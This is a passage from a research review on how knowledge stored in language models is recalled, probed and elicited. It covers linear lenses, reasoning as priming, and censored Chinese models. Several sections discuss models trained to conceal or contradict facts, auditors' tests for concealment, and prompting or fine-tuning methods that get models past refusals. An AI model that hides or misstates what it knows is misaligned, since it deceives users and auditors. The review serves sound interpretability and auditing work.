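Each token a model generates gives it another pass through its layers, which it may use for further computation whatever the token is. The content of the tokens may also help, because writing down related facts could make the right one easier to retrieve. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni et al., March 2026) calls these effects the computational buffer and factual priming. It used models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, so the stored facts are the same in both conditions. The experiments that separate the two effects used Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a difficult factual benchmark, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions.

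To isolate the effect of extra computation, the researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on EntityQuestions. To test whether reasoning mode alone explained the gain, the researchers kept that mode but included the sentence only once. The repeated version did consistently better, so the additional tokens must have helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, adding filler improved accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens and reduced it beyond that.

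To isolate the content, the researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned while reasoning and removed any statement that gave away the answer. Giving the model this list with reasoning switched off worked considerably better than giving it filler of similar length. When they replaced the reasoning with the list, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as with its full reasoning, using far fewer tokens.

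For example, without reasoning, the model named "Jitari Malla" as the tenth king of Nepal. With the extracted facts, which included a list of earlier kings, it correctly answered Birendra. With filler, it named the seventh king. The filter removed only statements that explicitly linked the answer to the question, so the answer could still appear elsewhere in the extracted facts. Part of the priming effect may come from the model recognising it there.

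The paper attributes most of the benefit of reasoning to priming. Its main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, with $k$ up to 100. Filler never matched real reasoning on this measure. The difference seems small for a single answer, however. The paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy with reasoning was 27.9 percent on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9 percent on EntityQuestions, both less than two points above its accuracy with filler.

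Priming can also mislead a model, because the related facts may be false. On EntityQuestions, 71.1 percent of the reasoning traces with only correct facts led to the right answer, compared with 32.2 percent of those with at least one error. Much of this difference arises because models make more errors on hard questions, both in the related facts and in the final answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared traces for the same question, the difference was smaller but remained.

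### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a reward, can improve recall without any reasoning at answer time. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to give short answers immediately. For each training question, the model generated several answers, another language model judged each one, and training made the correct answers more likely. The researchers removed test questions about any fact in the training data, so the model could not have learned the tested answers directly. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, instead applied reinforcement learning to the reasoning that precedes the answer.

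Accuracy rose by an average of about 27 percent relative to its starting level. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 30.2 to 46.4 percent. On SimpleQA, where the models started at around 4 to 5 percent, accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The training depends on the model occasionally producing a correct answer, which can then be rewarded.

To see which facts the training had helped the models recall, Yang and colleagues took 128 samples per question from each original model and looked at the Natural Questions test items that it had failed. If the correct answer appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, the trained model got the question right about 52 percent of the time. If it never appeared, the trained model was right 6 to 13 percent of the time. The original model could probably have produced some of these answers with more sampling, since an answer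 with a probability of 1 percent will be missing from 128 samples more than a quarter of the time. Others may be lucky guesses by the trained model.

The trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the original models did with 16 or 32, but most of the difference disappeared at 256 attempts. This suggests that the training added few new facts and mainly raised the probability of correct answers that the original models already gave occasionally. Reasoning may do more than that, because its advantage in *Thinking to Recall* persisted or grew with up to 100 attempts, although that study used different models and questions.

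The most useful training questions were those whose answer had never appeared in the 128 samples. Training on these alone achieved 83 percent of the full gain, while training on an equally large set of questions that the model sometimes answered correctly achieved 70 percent. These figures add up to more than 100 percent, so the 83 percent isn't the share of the full gain that the first set was responsible for.

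Some of the improvement may come from models learning what kind of answer a dataset expects, such as a full date instead of a year, rather than from better recall. On PopQA, ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 17.0 to 22.1 percent, close to the 22.3 percent it reached with reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning on one dataset usually improved results on the others too, which is harder to explain by the conventions of a single dataset.

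### The attribute lens

A model may also fail to state a fact because something else in the prompt pulls the output towards a different answer. For such cases, Hernandez and colleagues introduced the attribute lens in 2023. It takes a hidden state $h$ from any layer of the running model, applies the linear map for a chosen relation $r$, and converts the result into token probabilities with the model's own output step $D$:

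$$
\text{lens}_r(h) = D\big(\mathrm{LRE}_r(h)\big)
$$

Without the map, this method is the logit lens, an older technique that shows which next token a hidden state favours. The attribute lens shows which value the hidden state favours for the chosen relation, whether or not the model is about to output it. For example, when GPT-J reads "Bill Bradley was a", we can use one lens to look for the sport he played (basketball) and another to look for the university he attended (Princeton).

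In the test with England and Oslo, the prompt repeats a falsehood. The researchers also tried stating the falsehood once and adding the instruction "Repeat exactly".

| Where the true value ranks | First | In the top two | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated falsehood, model output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Repeated falsehood, attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| "Repeat exactly", model output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
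| "Repeat exactly", attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

Some of what the lens finds is also visible in the output probabilities. After a repeated falsehood, the true value is the model's second most likely output about 31 percent of the time, so someone who knew the false word in the prompt could rule it out and take the next most likely word. The lens still does much better, particularly with the explicit instruction. But GPT-J states all these facts correctly without the distraction, so the results don't show that the lens can find facts the model never states.

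Later studies have questioned how specific these maps are. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties. For example, the maps for a capital city's country and a dish's country both pick out the country associated with the subject.

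*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) builds a lens that depends only on the type of entity, not the relation. Across 28 relations, the higher this lens ranked the model's own answers, the better the relation's linear map tended to reproduce them (correlation 0.74). The maps may therefore work best for whatever a model is inclined to say about an entity anyway. For example, London is so closely associated with England that a lens might show it without isolating the relation "capital of".

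Ravfogel and colleagues found that linear maps trained on more examples can recover values for many relations. They scored each map by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct value always ranks first. Scores at the best layers averaged 0.69 for facts about people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films. But these maps are trained on labelled values, so they need the same controls as any other probe.

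### A first test for an auditor

When a probe can decode a fact that the model doesn't state, an auditor should start by assuming a recall failure, since these are common even in models that weren't trained to hide anything. The simplest check is to ask again several times and let the model reason before it answers. The auditor can also add worked examples, reverse the question or supply the beginning of a document that would naturally contain the fact. None of this requires access to the hidden states. If the answer then appears, failed recall is the most likely explanation, although a model trained to hide a fact could also reveal it while reasoning. The auditor should also check that the model gives the answer consistently, because reasoning sometimes produces a correct guess.

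If a model still doesn't give the answer after reasoning, that is only weak evidence that it is concealing it. Of the stored facts that GPT-5 could not recall directly, it still missed more than a third when it reasoned. Models not trained to reason recover even fewer.

Comparing the suspicious facts with similar ones would be more informative. Suppose reasoning recovers half of the missed facts about a range of companies, but none of ten missed facts about one particular company. If the facts were independent, this would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Facts about the same company are not fully independent, because they often come from the same few documents. The auditor should therefore choose comparison companies that are about equally well documented and ask about them in the same direction.

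## Facts the model can state but a linear probe does not find

A probe can also fail on facts that a model states correctly. Linear methods, for example, failed to recover the names of companies' chief executives from GPT-J, though the model could supply them. When a probe finds nothing, the model may lack the fact, or the probe may be reading the wrong part of the network or looking for the wrong kind of pattern. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need facts they know the model has learned, and one way to get them is to train a model on invented facts.

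### Biographies of invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a city of work, which was always the city of the employer's headquarters. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, studied at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. They used templates to write a six-sentence biography of each person and trained small language models from scratch on only these biographies. In the basic version, each person had one biography, and the six facts always came in the same order.

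The models memorised the biographies well enough that, given the text up to an attribute, they predicted its first token correctly more than 99 percent of the time. Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and asked the same questions about the other half. The models answered only 9.7 percent of these correctly on average. A model more than five times larger, trained with 1,350 passes over the biographies, did no better. It answered the questions about the people in the fine-tuning data almost perfectly, so it had no trouble with the question format.

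To locate the missing facts, the researchers trained two kinds of probe on the last hidden layer. The first reads the model's state at six points along the biography, each just before one of the attributes, and is trained to predict all the attributes from each point. If the model had linked Forger's employer to her name, the probe should have found "Meta Platforms" near the start of the text. Its accuracy on employers instead stayed at around 2 percent, about the same as always guessing the most common employer, until the token immediately before the employer, where it jumped to almost 100 percent. The model had apparently learned to predict the company from the preceding birth date, university and major rather than from the person's name.

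The second probe gets only the person's full name, between a start and an end marker, and reads the state at the end marker. Across training sets, its accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on the questions. When the probe could not find an attribute from the name, fine-tuning generally could not teach the model to state it in reply to a question.

Allen-Zhu and Li call both probes "nearly linear" because training also makes a small adjustment to the model's token embeddings. This extra freedom makes the probes' failures more convincing and their successes slightly less impressive. A probe on the last layer could still miss a fact that an earlier layer contains, but they also tried fine-tuning all of the model's parameters, which could have used such a fact, and that failed too.

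### What rewording changes

The models did much better when the training data described each person in several ways.

| Biographies per person | Employer decodable before any attribute appears | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | about 2% | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in a fixed order | 5.5% | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 99.9% | 96.6% |

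*The last column averages over all six attributes.*

With a fixed order, the employer always comes fifth, so the model can keep predicting it from the attributes before it. Rewording alone mostly helped with attributes closer to the name, which is why the average in the second row is so much higher than the figure for employers. Shuffling removes this shortcut because the employer sometimes comes first, and the model must then predict it from the name alone.

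Shuffling does not fully remove the shortcut if two facts always appear together. In another version of the data, the order varied except that the employer always came before the city of work. A probe found the city much more easily once the employer had appeared in the text. The model had partly stored the city as a fact about the company, so a probe on the person's name would underestimate what the model can state about where that person works.

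These results complicate the suggestion that hidden knowledge consists of facts a model would state in the right context. If Calderon and colleagues' tests were run on a model trained on one biography per person, the model would complete the passage about Forger but fail the questions, so her employer would count as a recall failure. Yet a probe on her name would not find her employer. A probe can therefore miss a fact that the model has stored and can reproduce, at least if the model has seen it in only one text.

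Large models learn from much more varied text, and some of the benefit extends to entities with little text of their own. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people with five varied biographies each to the training data. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. The added text had to be similar in form to the original biographies, and accuracy stayed low when they added Wikipedia and books instead. An obscure company that appears only in unusual documents, such as regulatory filings, might therefore still be stored in a way that a probe on its name misses. This is a guess based on small models and artificial text.

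### Capitals and fathers

In models trained on ordinary text, how well a linear map works depends heavily on the relation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, published in October 2026, fitted linear relational embeddings to OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The map for a country's capital matched the model's answer 87.5 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent for the map for a person's father.

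The figure for fathers measures how often the map gives the same first token as OLMo-3-7B, whether or not that token is correct. The test also included people whose fathers the model may only have been guessing, so the figure does not show that the model knows the other 92.5 percent. The GPT-J result for chief executives is better evidence of a reverse gap, because Hernandez and colleagues kept only the companies for which the model gave the right name. But their linear methods learned from at most eight examples, so a probe with more training data might have done better.

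Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the relations with the worst results mostly had names of people or companies as their values. They suggest that there are too many possible values for the model to encode reliably in linear form at a single layer. The number of possible values also affects how hard the test is. A map from first names to genders only has to choose between two answers, while a map from people to their fathers has almost as many possible answers as there are people.

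### The entity lens

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* proposes that the difference depends mainly on what the subject's representation makes the model likely to mention. If a model tends to mention Paris whenever France comes up, a linear map should find "Paris" easily. Few people are known for who their father is, so the father's name may be much less prominent in the hidden state.

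The paper tests this with the entity lens, which reads what the model is disposed to say about an entity before anyone asks a specific question. For each type of entity, such as countries, the researchers take eight reference entities and put each into the sentence "… is known for". For each reference entity $i$, they then compute a Jacobian $J_i$ like those behind a linear relational embedding. To read a new entity $e$ with hidden state $s_e$, they compute one of two averages:

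$$
\mathrm{NEL}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\, s_e, \qquad \mathrm{CEL}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J_i\,(s_e - s_i)
$$

Here $n$ is the number of reference entities and $s_i$ is the hidden state of reference entity $i$. The model's output matrix turns either result into a ranking of tokens. The first (noncontrastive) shows what the model associates with the entity. The second (contrastive) shows what distinguishes the entity from the reference entities, so for Russia it might favour "Kremlin" over "Europe". Neither version uses a question about the relation or examples of its values.

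Across 28 relations, the contrastive lens's ranking of the model's own answers correlated at 0.74 with how well the linear maps reproduced them. For the noncontrastive lens, the correlation was 0.77. Controlling for how many subjects share each value and how common the answer tokens are raised the contrastive lens's correlation slightly, to 0.78. That correlation also held up when any one type of entity was excluded.

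To check the idea without the lens, the researchers let the model write freely about each entity. The text mentioned the right country for 96 percent of cities and the right father for 11 percent of people. Across 14 relations, values that appeared more often in free text tended to appear more often among the lens's top five tokens.

Another experiment separated the part of each linear map that depends on the subject from the constant for the relation. The researchers chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model gives both cities correctly. The map for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. When the researchers replaced its subject part with the one from the map for largest cities, it still gave 12 correct capitals. The subject part therefore seems largely interchangeable between these two relations, and the constant seems to shift the result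 towards the capital. Both versions of the map missed ten capitals that the model states correctly.

The lens is a rough guide, though. In six other models, the correlation for the contrastive version was between 0.43 and 0.69. The older logit lens did better in three of them, but by a clear margin only in Qwen3 8B. Within a single relation, the lens was poor at predicting which individual facts the map would find, with a median correlation of 0.24. An auditor could use the lens to identify relations for which a linear probe is likely to fail, but it would be much less useful for predicting whether the probe would find an individual fact, such as the chief executive of a particular company.

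### Verbalizable representations

The entity lens adapts the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026). The Jacobian lens is meant to find the representations that a model is ready to put into words. For each layer, the researchers computed how a change in a hidden state affects the final states at the same position and all later ones, and averaged this over a thousand varied texts to remove effects specific to one text. Multiplying a hidden state by the resulting matrix and applying the model's output step gives a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to produce at some point. The entity lens instead averages over versions of a single sentence, each with a different entity, to pick up associations specific to one type of entity.

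The words the lens lists often name something the model uses but does not write. For example, the model can complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" without mentioning spiders. The lens shows "spider" partway through, and replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

According to Anthropic's research summary *A global workspace in language models* (2026), these representations account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the model doesn't need them to recall simple facts. When the researchers removed the most active ones, the model still spoke fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it largely lost the ability to reason in multiple steps. A model may therefore state a simple fact that the lens never shows. The lens also reads only single tokens and gives mostly noise in roughly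 the first third of the network, so failing to find a fact about a company with a long name would be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### A different target for the probe

A relation may also look non-linear because of how researchers fit the map. Ravfogel and colleagues argued in May 2026 that hidden states do encode a subject's attributes linearly, and that a probe can find them if it is trained on a different target. They trained a map whose output points in the same direction as the answer token's row in the output matrix, whereas a linear relational embedding approximates the last-layer hidden state. They used many more examples than Hernandez and colleagues, and ignored the length of the predicted vector because fitting it had made the predictions shrink.

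Training a map to predict a direction has an advantage for relations with many values, such as a person's father. An ordinary classifier can only output values from its training data, so it cannot predict a father who appears only in the test set. A map that predicts a direction can in principle produce any token in the vocabulary.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on human-curated facts from T-REx, a dataset that links Wikipedia text to Wikidata. They kept only facts for which the first token of the answer was among the model's top three predictions. In three models, the map's first choice was correct for 53 to 55 percent of held-out facts, compared with 14 to 18 percent for always giving the relation's most common answer. This is good evidence that many attributes are linearly decodable, but the map still missed almost half of the facts that the models could state or nearly state.

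It is also unclear how much of the signal is stored knowledge. On the researchers' own dataset, the maps for facts about people had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 at the best layer and 0.44 at the input, before the model had processed the name. The only information at the input is the last token of the name, which is usually part of a surname. A surname is a good clue to someone's native language and a fair one to their birthplace, so some of the score probably comes from such clues.

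The two sets of findings may not conflict. Ravfogel and colleagues report averages over several relations, and the average for companies could be respectable even if one relation, such as the chief executive, stays close to zero. The averages do show that when one linear method fails on a relation, this is only weak evidence that the hidden states contain no linear signal for it. Before reporting a negative result, researchers should therefore try more than one target and use as many training examples as the relation allows.

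### Linear relations and made-up answers

The relations that are easiest to decode are also those for which models most readily make up answers. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four open models about invented subjects, such as who runs the company Dalete Systems or which constellation contains the star Bolo-03459. They used 200 questions for each of 15 relations. Because the subjects don't exist, the models should decline to answer, so they counted any specific answer as a hallucination.

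They measured how linear each relation is on real subjects. After fitting a linear map from the subject's representation $s$ to the value's representation $o$, they computed how much closer the map's output $\hat{o}$ is to the right value than the subject's own representation is, on held-out pairs:

$$
\Delta\cos = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\right]
$$

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the paper's examples, the relation between a star and its constellation scores 0.92, and the relation between a company and its chief executive scores 0.62. The more linear the relation, the more often the models made up an answer, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84. For known subjects, wrong answers were also more plausible when the relation was more linear. Wrong answers for linear relations were usually real things of the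 right type, whereas for less linear relations the models often invented a person.

Lu and colleagues suggest that a linear relation lets the model easily map any subject to a value of the right type, even when it has no fact to retrieve. They stress that their evidence is only correlational. Another possible explanation is that guessing is easier when there are few possible answers, as with constellations or countries. Linearity still predicted hallucination after they accounted for simple statistics of the possible answers, but they could not fully separate the two explanations. The instruction to answer "with a single short phrase" may also have encouraged guessing, although that would apply to every relation.

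If the suggestion is right, a linear map that works well for a relation may partly serve to produce plausible values. The relation between a product and its maker, as in the Volvo B58 example, is among the more linear ones, at 0.92. When asked who developed the iISO flash shoe, a camera fitting, a model answered "Nike", presumably because of the word "shoe". A probe's ability to name a maker for every product would therefore be weak evidence that the model has stored the maker of any particular one.

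Linear decodability is still some evidence of knowledge. When the models attempted real facts, they were more often correct on the more linear relations, and a map that finds the right value among hundreds has used real information about the subject. But the evidence should come from specific values that are hard to guess. A useful control would be to apply the same map to invented names. If it returns "Scorpius" as confidently for a star that doesn't exist as for a real one, we can't use its confidence to judge whether the model knows the real star's constellation. Lu and colleagues compared relations but did not apply their maps to the invented subjects.

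### How a probe misses a fact

Probes usually read the last token of a name, but that token does not always identify the entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the entity lens returned "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* attributes to confusion with the rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star rho01 Cnc, it returned words about machining, where CNC stands for computer numerical control. In such cases, adding context such as "the actor" may help more than improving the probe.

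Most of these methods score only the first token of the value, which inflates the probe's success rate. OLMo-3-7B's first token for where someone studied was "University" for 54 of 91 people, so a probe can agree with the model without identifying any university.

The best layer to probe differs between relations and also depends on the input text. When GPT-J read a sentence about which sport an athlete plays, Hernandez and colleagues could decode the sport from layers 7 to 17, after which the linear map's accuracy fell sharply. When they removed the words about sport, so that the answer directly followed the name, accuracy no longer dropped in the later layers. They suggest that late layers discard information about the current word to make room for information about the next one. Researchers can check every layer, but they need separate data to choose the best one, or their choice will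 partly reflect chance.

The model may also encode the fact non-linearly, which may be why a linear probe only roughly ranks populations that Llama 3.1 8B states exactly. A more flexible probe may recover more, but it can also learn the task from its training labels, so it needs stricter controls.

Linear probes have the most trouble with values that the model computes only when asked for them. Ravfogel and colleagues trained some of their small networks with the subjects' vectors frozen at random values, so that the vectors could not store any facts. With long enough vectors, these networks still answered every question correctly, but a linear probe on the subjects' vectors did no better than chance. The facts were in the networks' other weights, and the value appeared only once the relation was given. Probes on the networks' hidden states, further along in the computation, did somewhat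 better.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that something similar may happen in a full-sized model. They asked Anthropic's Claude for the capital, language, continent and currency of France, each time replacing the internal pattern for "France" with the one for "China". The answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. If the hidden state had already contained "Paris" and "euro" as separate parts, swapping only the country should have left them in place. It seems more likely that later layers looked up each value from the country's identity. However, capitals are among the easiest facts to decode linearly in other models, so a model may well both store a value in the hidden state and look it up in later layers.

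A probe can often recover such a value if the input names the relation, for instance if the text ends just before the answer. But the probe may then be detecting the answer the model is about to give, so the result no longer shows what the name alone activates. If the model has learned to withhold the fact, it may never form that answer.

### How much a failed probe proves

The best way to judge a negative result is to run the same probe on facts of the same relation that the model states. Suppose an auditor is testing whether a model has stored a fact, and the probe does not return the value the auditor knows to be true. If we take the two OLMo-3-7B figures as the rates at which a map finds facts the model has stored, a map for capitals would miss a stored fact 12.5 percent of the time and an absent one almost every time. A miss is then about eight times as likely if the model lacks the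 fact. A map for fathers would miss a stored fact 92.5 percent of the time, so the ratio is only about 1.08, and a miss is almost no evidence that the model lacks the fact.

Even the first ratio is probably too generous, because it comes from answers that the model gives readily. A fact that the model rarely states may be less prominent in its hidden states and harder to decode. A fairer test would use facts from the same relation that are about as obscure as the one in question and that the model has stated at least once, for example when continuing a document.

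## Facts the model declines to state or denies

Training can also lead a model to suppress a fact it has available. Most companies train their chat models to decline certain questions, and Chinese developers also train theirs to follow the government's line on politically sensitive subjects. This training targets only what the model writes, unlike unlearning, which aims to remove the knowledge itself.

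### How training can block an answer

A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model through further training, known as post-training. To teach it to refuse certain kinds of question, they show it examples paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until a refusal becomes its most probable reply. This training doesn't penalise the model for having the answer in its hidden states. The model can learn to refuse by recognising the kind of question, which is presumably easier than erasing every possible answer.

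Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the internals of the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They gave each version pairs of statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", and asked whether each statement was true. They then copied one hidden state at a time from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, and recorded how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token produced a map of where the fact affects the answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of the base and post-trained versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements.

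Copying hidden states from the base model into the tuned one almost always worked, while copying in the other direction often failed. The tuned model can therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, although it has developed new ones. The direction that separates true statements from false ones was similar in both models, but the direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, which earlier research had linked to refusal, was different.

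We would expect these results if post-training adds a refusal and leaves the model's representation of the facts unchanged. But the tuned models freely state facts like the location of Paris, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to information that training discourages a model from giving.

### Attributes that chat models refuse to give

In July 2025, Shrivastava and Holtzman directly studied information that models refuse to give. They used 222 countries and territories, 939 occupations, 2,282 national leaders who held office between 1989 and 2023, and 1,000 invented names. For each group, they asked Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B about roughly a dozen numerical attributes, such as the share of an occupation's members with a criminal record or a leader's net worth. The models refused 63 percent of the questions on average.

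The researchers got the models to give the refused answers by prompting them differently, then trained probes to predict the numbers in those answers from the neutral sentence that names only the entity. In Gemma 2 9B, the correlation on held-out entities was around 0.7 for most attributes and above 0.9 for some. The two smaller models did considerably worse, but still reached about 0.6 in many cases. Probes worked best on countries.

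These correlations are probably a little too high, because Shrivastava and Holtzman report the best layer for each attribute on the held-out entities. The answers also depended on which of two kinds of prompt the researchers used, and the probes predicted the answers to one much better than to the other. When they took the hidden states from that prompt instead of the neutral sentence, the correlations rose by more than 0.1 for nearly every attribute, so part of the answer seems to form only after the model has read the question.

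Gemma 2 9B refused every question about how many members of an occupation regularly lie, but it never refused to give an occupation's average income or a country's population, so the results for those two attributes are not evidence about refusal. The model also declined to give an invented person's age 88 percent of the time. Those refusals may have been correct, since an invented person has no real age.

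### Probes that transfer from the base model

If post-training only suppresses an answer, a probe trained on the base model should still work on the tuned one. Base models have not learned to refuse, so Shrivastava and Holtzman could ask them the questions directly. They trained probes to predict the base models' answers from their hidden states, applied the same probes to the tuned models' hidden states, and compared the predictions with the answers they had obtained from the tuned models.

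For many attributes, particularly those of countries, the transferred probes did about as well as probes trained on the tuned model itself. They did much worse on political leaders and invented names. The ordinary probes had often failed on those attributes too, so this doesn't show that training erased them.

A probe trained on the tuned model's answers could have learned quirks of the special prompting. The transfer rules this out as the explanation for the original result, because the transferred probe wasn't trained on those answers. It could still have relied on something more general than the attribute it was meant to predict. For instance, a country's wealth is related to its corruption, its infant mortality and many stereotypes about its people, so a single direction for wealth that survived post-training could make several of these probes succeed. Partial correlations, like those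 Takagi and colleagues computed for birth years and careers, would show how much each probe adds.

### Pairwise comparisons

To find out whether the tuned models use the information, Shrivastava and Holtzman asked them to compare entities, for example to choose which of two countries has more income inequality. They sampled 15,000 pairs for each attribute and converted the choices into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each entity $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ such that

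$$
P(i \text{ chosen over } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}
$$

The strengths that best fit the model's choices give its implicit ranking. In Gemma 2 9B, the rank correlation between these strengths and the probe's predictions exceeded 0.7 for the average IQ of an occupation and for the percentage of its members who are women. Correlations were higher on average for countries than for occupations.

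Shrivastava and Holtzman conclude that the models actively use the information they refuse to state. The comparisons give only limited support for this, because they name the attribute and so require the same judgement in another form. The models usually refuse such comparisons too, so the researchers again needed special prompting. One of the two best examples hardly involves refusal, since Gemma 2 9B declined only 10 percent of the direct questions about the percentage of women.

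A better test would use a task that the model does not refuse. The researchers describe, but did not run, an experiment in which a user mentions their occupation and asks what to study. The model's advice might depend on its estimate of how intelligent people in that job are. Changing the hidden state along the probe's direction and checking whether the advice changes would provide causal evidence.

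### Opinions and inventions

Many of these attributes, such as how attractive a country is, have no true value, so a probe that predicts the model's answer has decoded an opinion, a stereotype or an invention. Shrivastava and Holtzman say they are interested in whether models will reveal the information, regardless of whether it is true. Their study is good evidence that a model can still tend toward a particular answer when it refuses to give one, but it doesn't establish that the model encodes a fact it refuses to state.

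A few of the refused attributes have published values. Gemma 2 9B declined to give a country's homicide rate 62 percent of the time and a leader's number of children 84 percent of the time. Comparing the probe's predictions with the published values would show whether the probe decodes any knowledge. The number of children is the closest to an ordinary entity fact, and it belongs to the group of attributes on which probes did badly.

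### Censored models as a natural test case

Political censorship is useful for testing methods of finding knowledge that a model withholds, because the correct answers are known. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on models trained to keep secrets, which may be unrealistically easy to uncover. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) instead used Chinese models that their developers had already trained to censor. The questions covered 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs.

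The researchers generated 960 questions, had Qwen3 32B answer each one five times, and kept the 100 with the least accurate answers, 10 for development and 90 for testing. To get reference facts, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model that discusses these subjects openly. They split the answers into individual claims and kept those that appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model. More than 1,500 facts remained. One is that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996 and settled in the United States.

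Each model answered every question ten times, and a language model judged whether each answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. A fact counts as stated if more of the ten answers gave it correctly than contradicted it.

| Model | Stated | Contradicted | Never mentioned | Stated with the best elicitation method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 68.8 | 22.2 | 9.0 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 26.5 | 43.8 | 29.8 | 73.2 |
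| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 49.1 | 92.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3 | 30.8 | 27.9 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 39.5 | 32.2 | 28.3 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (uncensored) | 97.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | – |

*Percentage of reference facts, over ten answers per question.*

On average, a single answer from Qwen3 32B stated 45 percent of the facts. 37 percent of its answers contradicted at least one fact, and only 6 percent were outright refusals. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the model answers badly, so these rates don't measure how often it censors in general. When choosing the questions, they also scored a refusal as more accurate than a falsehood, which favoured questions that produce false answers over questions that the model always refuses.

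### Evidence that the models know the answers

The last column of the table is the main evidence that the models have the censored information, because the elicitation methods did not supply the missing facts. They either changed the context around the question or briefly trained the model to be honest about unrelated matters. With these methods, the share of facts DeepSeek-R1 stated rose from about a quarter to more than nine-tenths. The censorship also seems fairly shallow, since even training on ordinary instructions, with no emphasis on honesty, made the answers more truthful.

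Failed recall is a less likely explanation here than for facts that training doesn't discourage models from stating. Reasoning fixed around half of the recall failures in Calderon and colleagues' tests, but Qwen3 32B stated 74.2 percent of censored facts with reasoning and 68.8 percent without it, a difference close to the margin of error. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before every answer and still left out or contradicted most of the facts until the context changed.

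Some of the recovered facts may be guesses, though. A model that stops following the official line could infer that an event led to arrests or that officials restricted a language in schools, especially when the question hints at it. It could hardly guess that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired Charter 08, the manifesto for which China imprisoned the writer Liu Xiaobo. Scoring such specific facts separately would give a better estimate of what the models know. Asking about invented crackdowns would show how readily they make up plausible details.

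Whether a model states a fact can also depend on the language of the question. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, reports that GLM-Z1, a 9-billion-parameter Chinese model, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 political questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Its English answers are good evidence that it has stored the facts it declines to give in Chinese.

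Frank also tried to remove the censorship by deleting the direction in the hidden states that separates politically sensitive questions from matched controls. He concludes that this produces accurate answers in three of four models, but the published counts for those three show a much smaller effect. Human raters judged 15 of 32 answers accurate before the deletion and 17 after it, while evasive answers fell from six to four. In the fourth model, Qwen3 8B, the deletion introduced factual errors, and 39 percent of answers described the wrong event, for example Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. A wrong answer after such an intervention is therefore not evidence that the model lacked the correct information beforehand.

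### Detecting the false answers

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether a probe can recognise a censored answer. They trained it on 306 pairs of conversations. In each pair, the model was told to give accurate information in one conversation and inaccurate information in the other, but it made the same true statement in both, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Because the statement didn't change, the probe could learn only how the instruction affected the hidden states. They then applied the probe to the censored models' ordinary answers.

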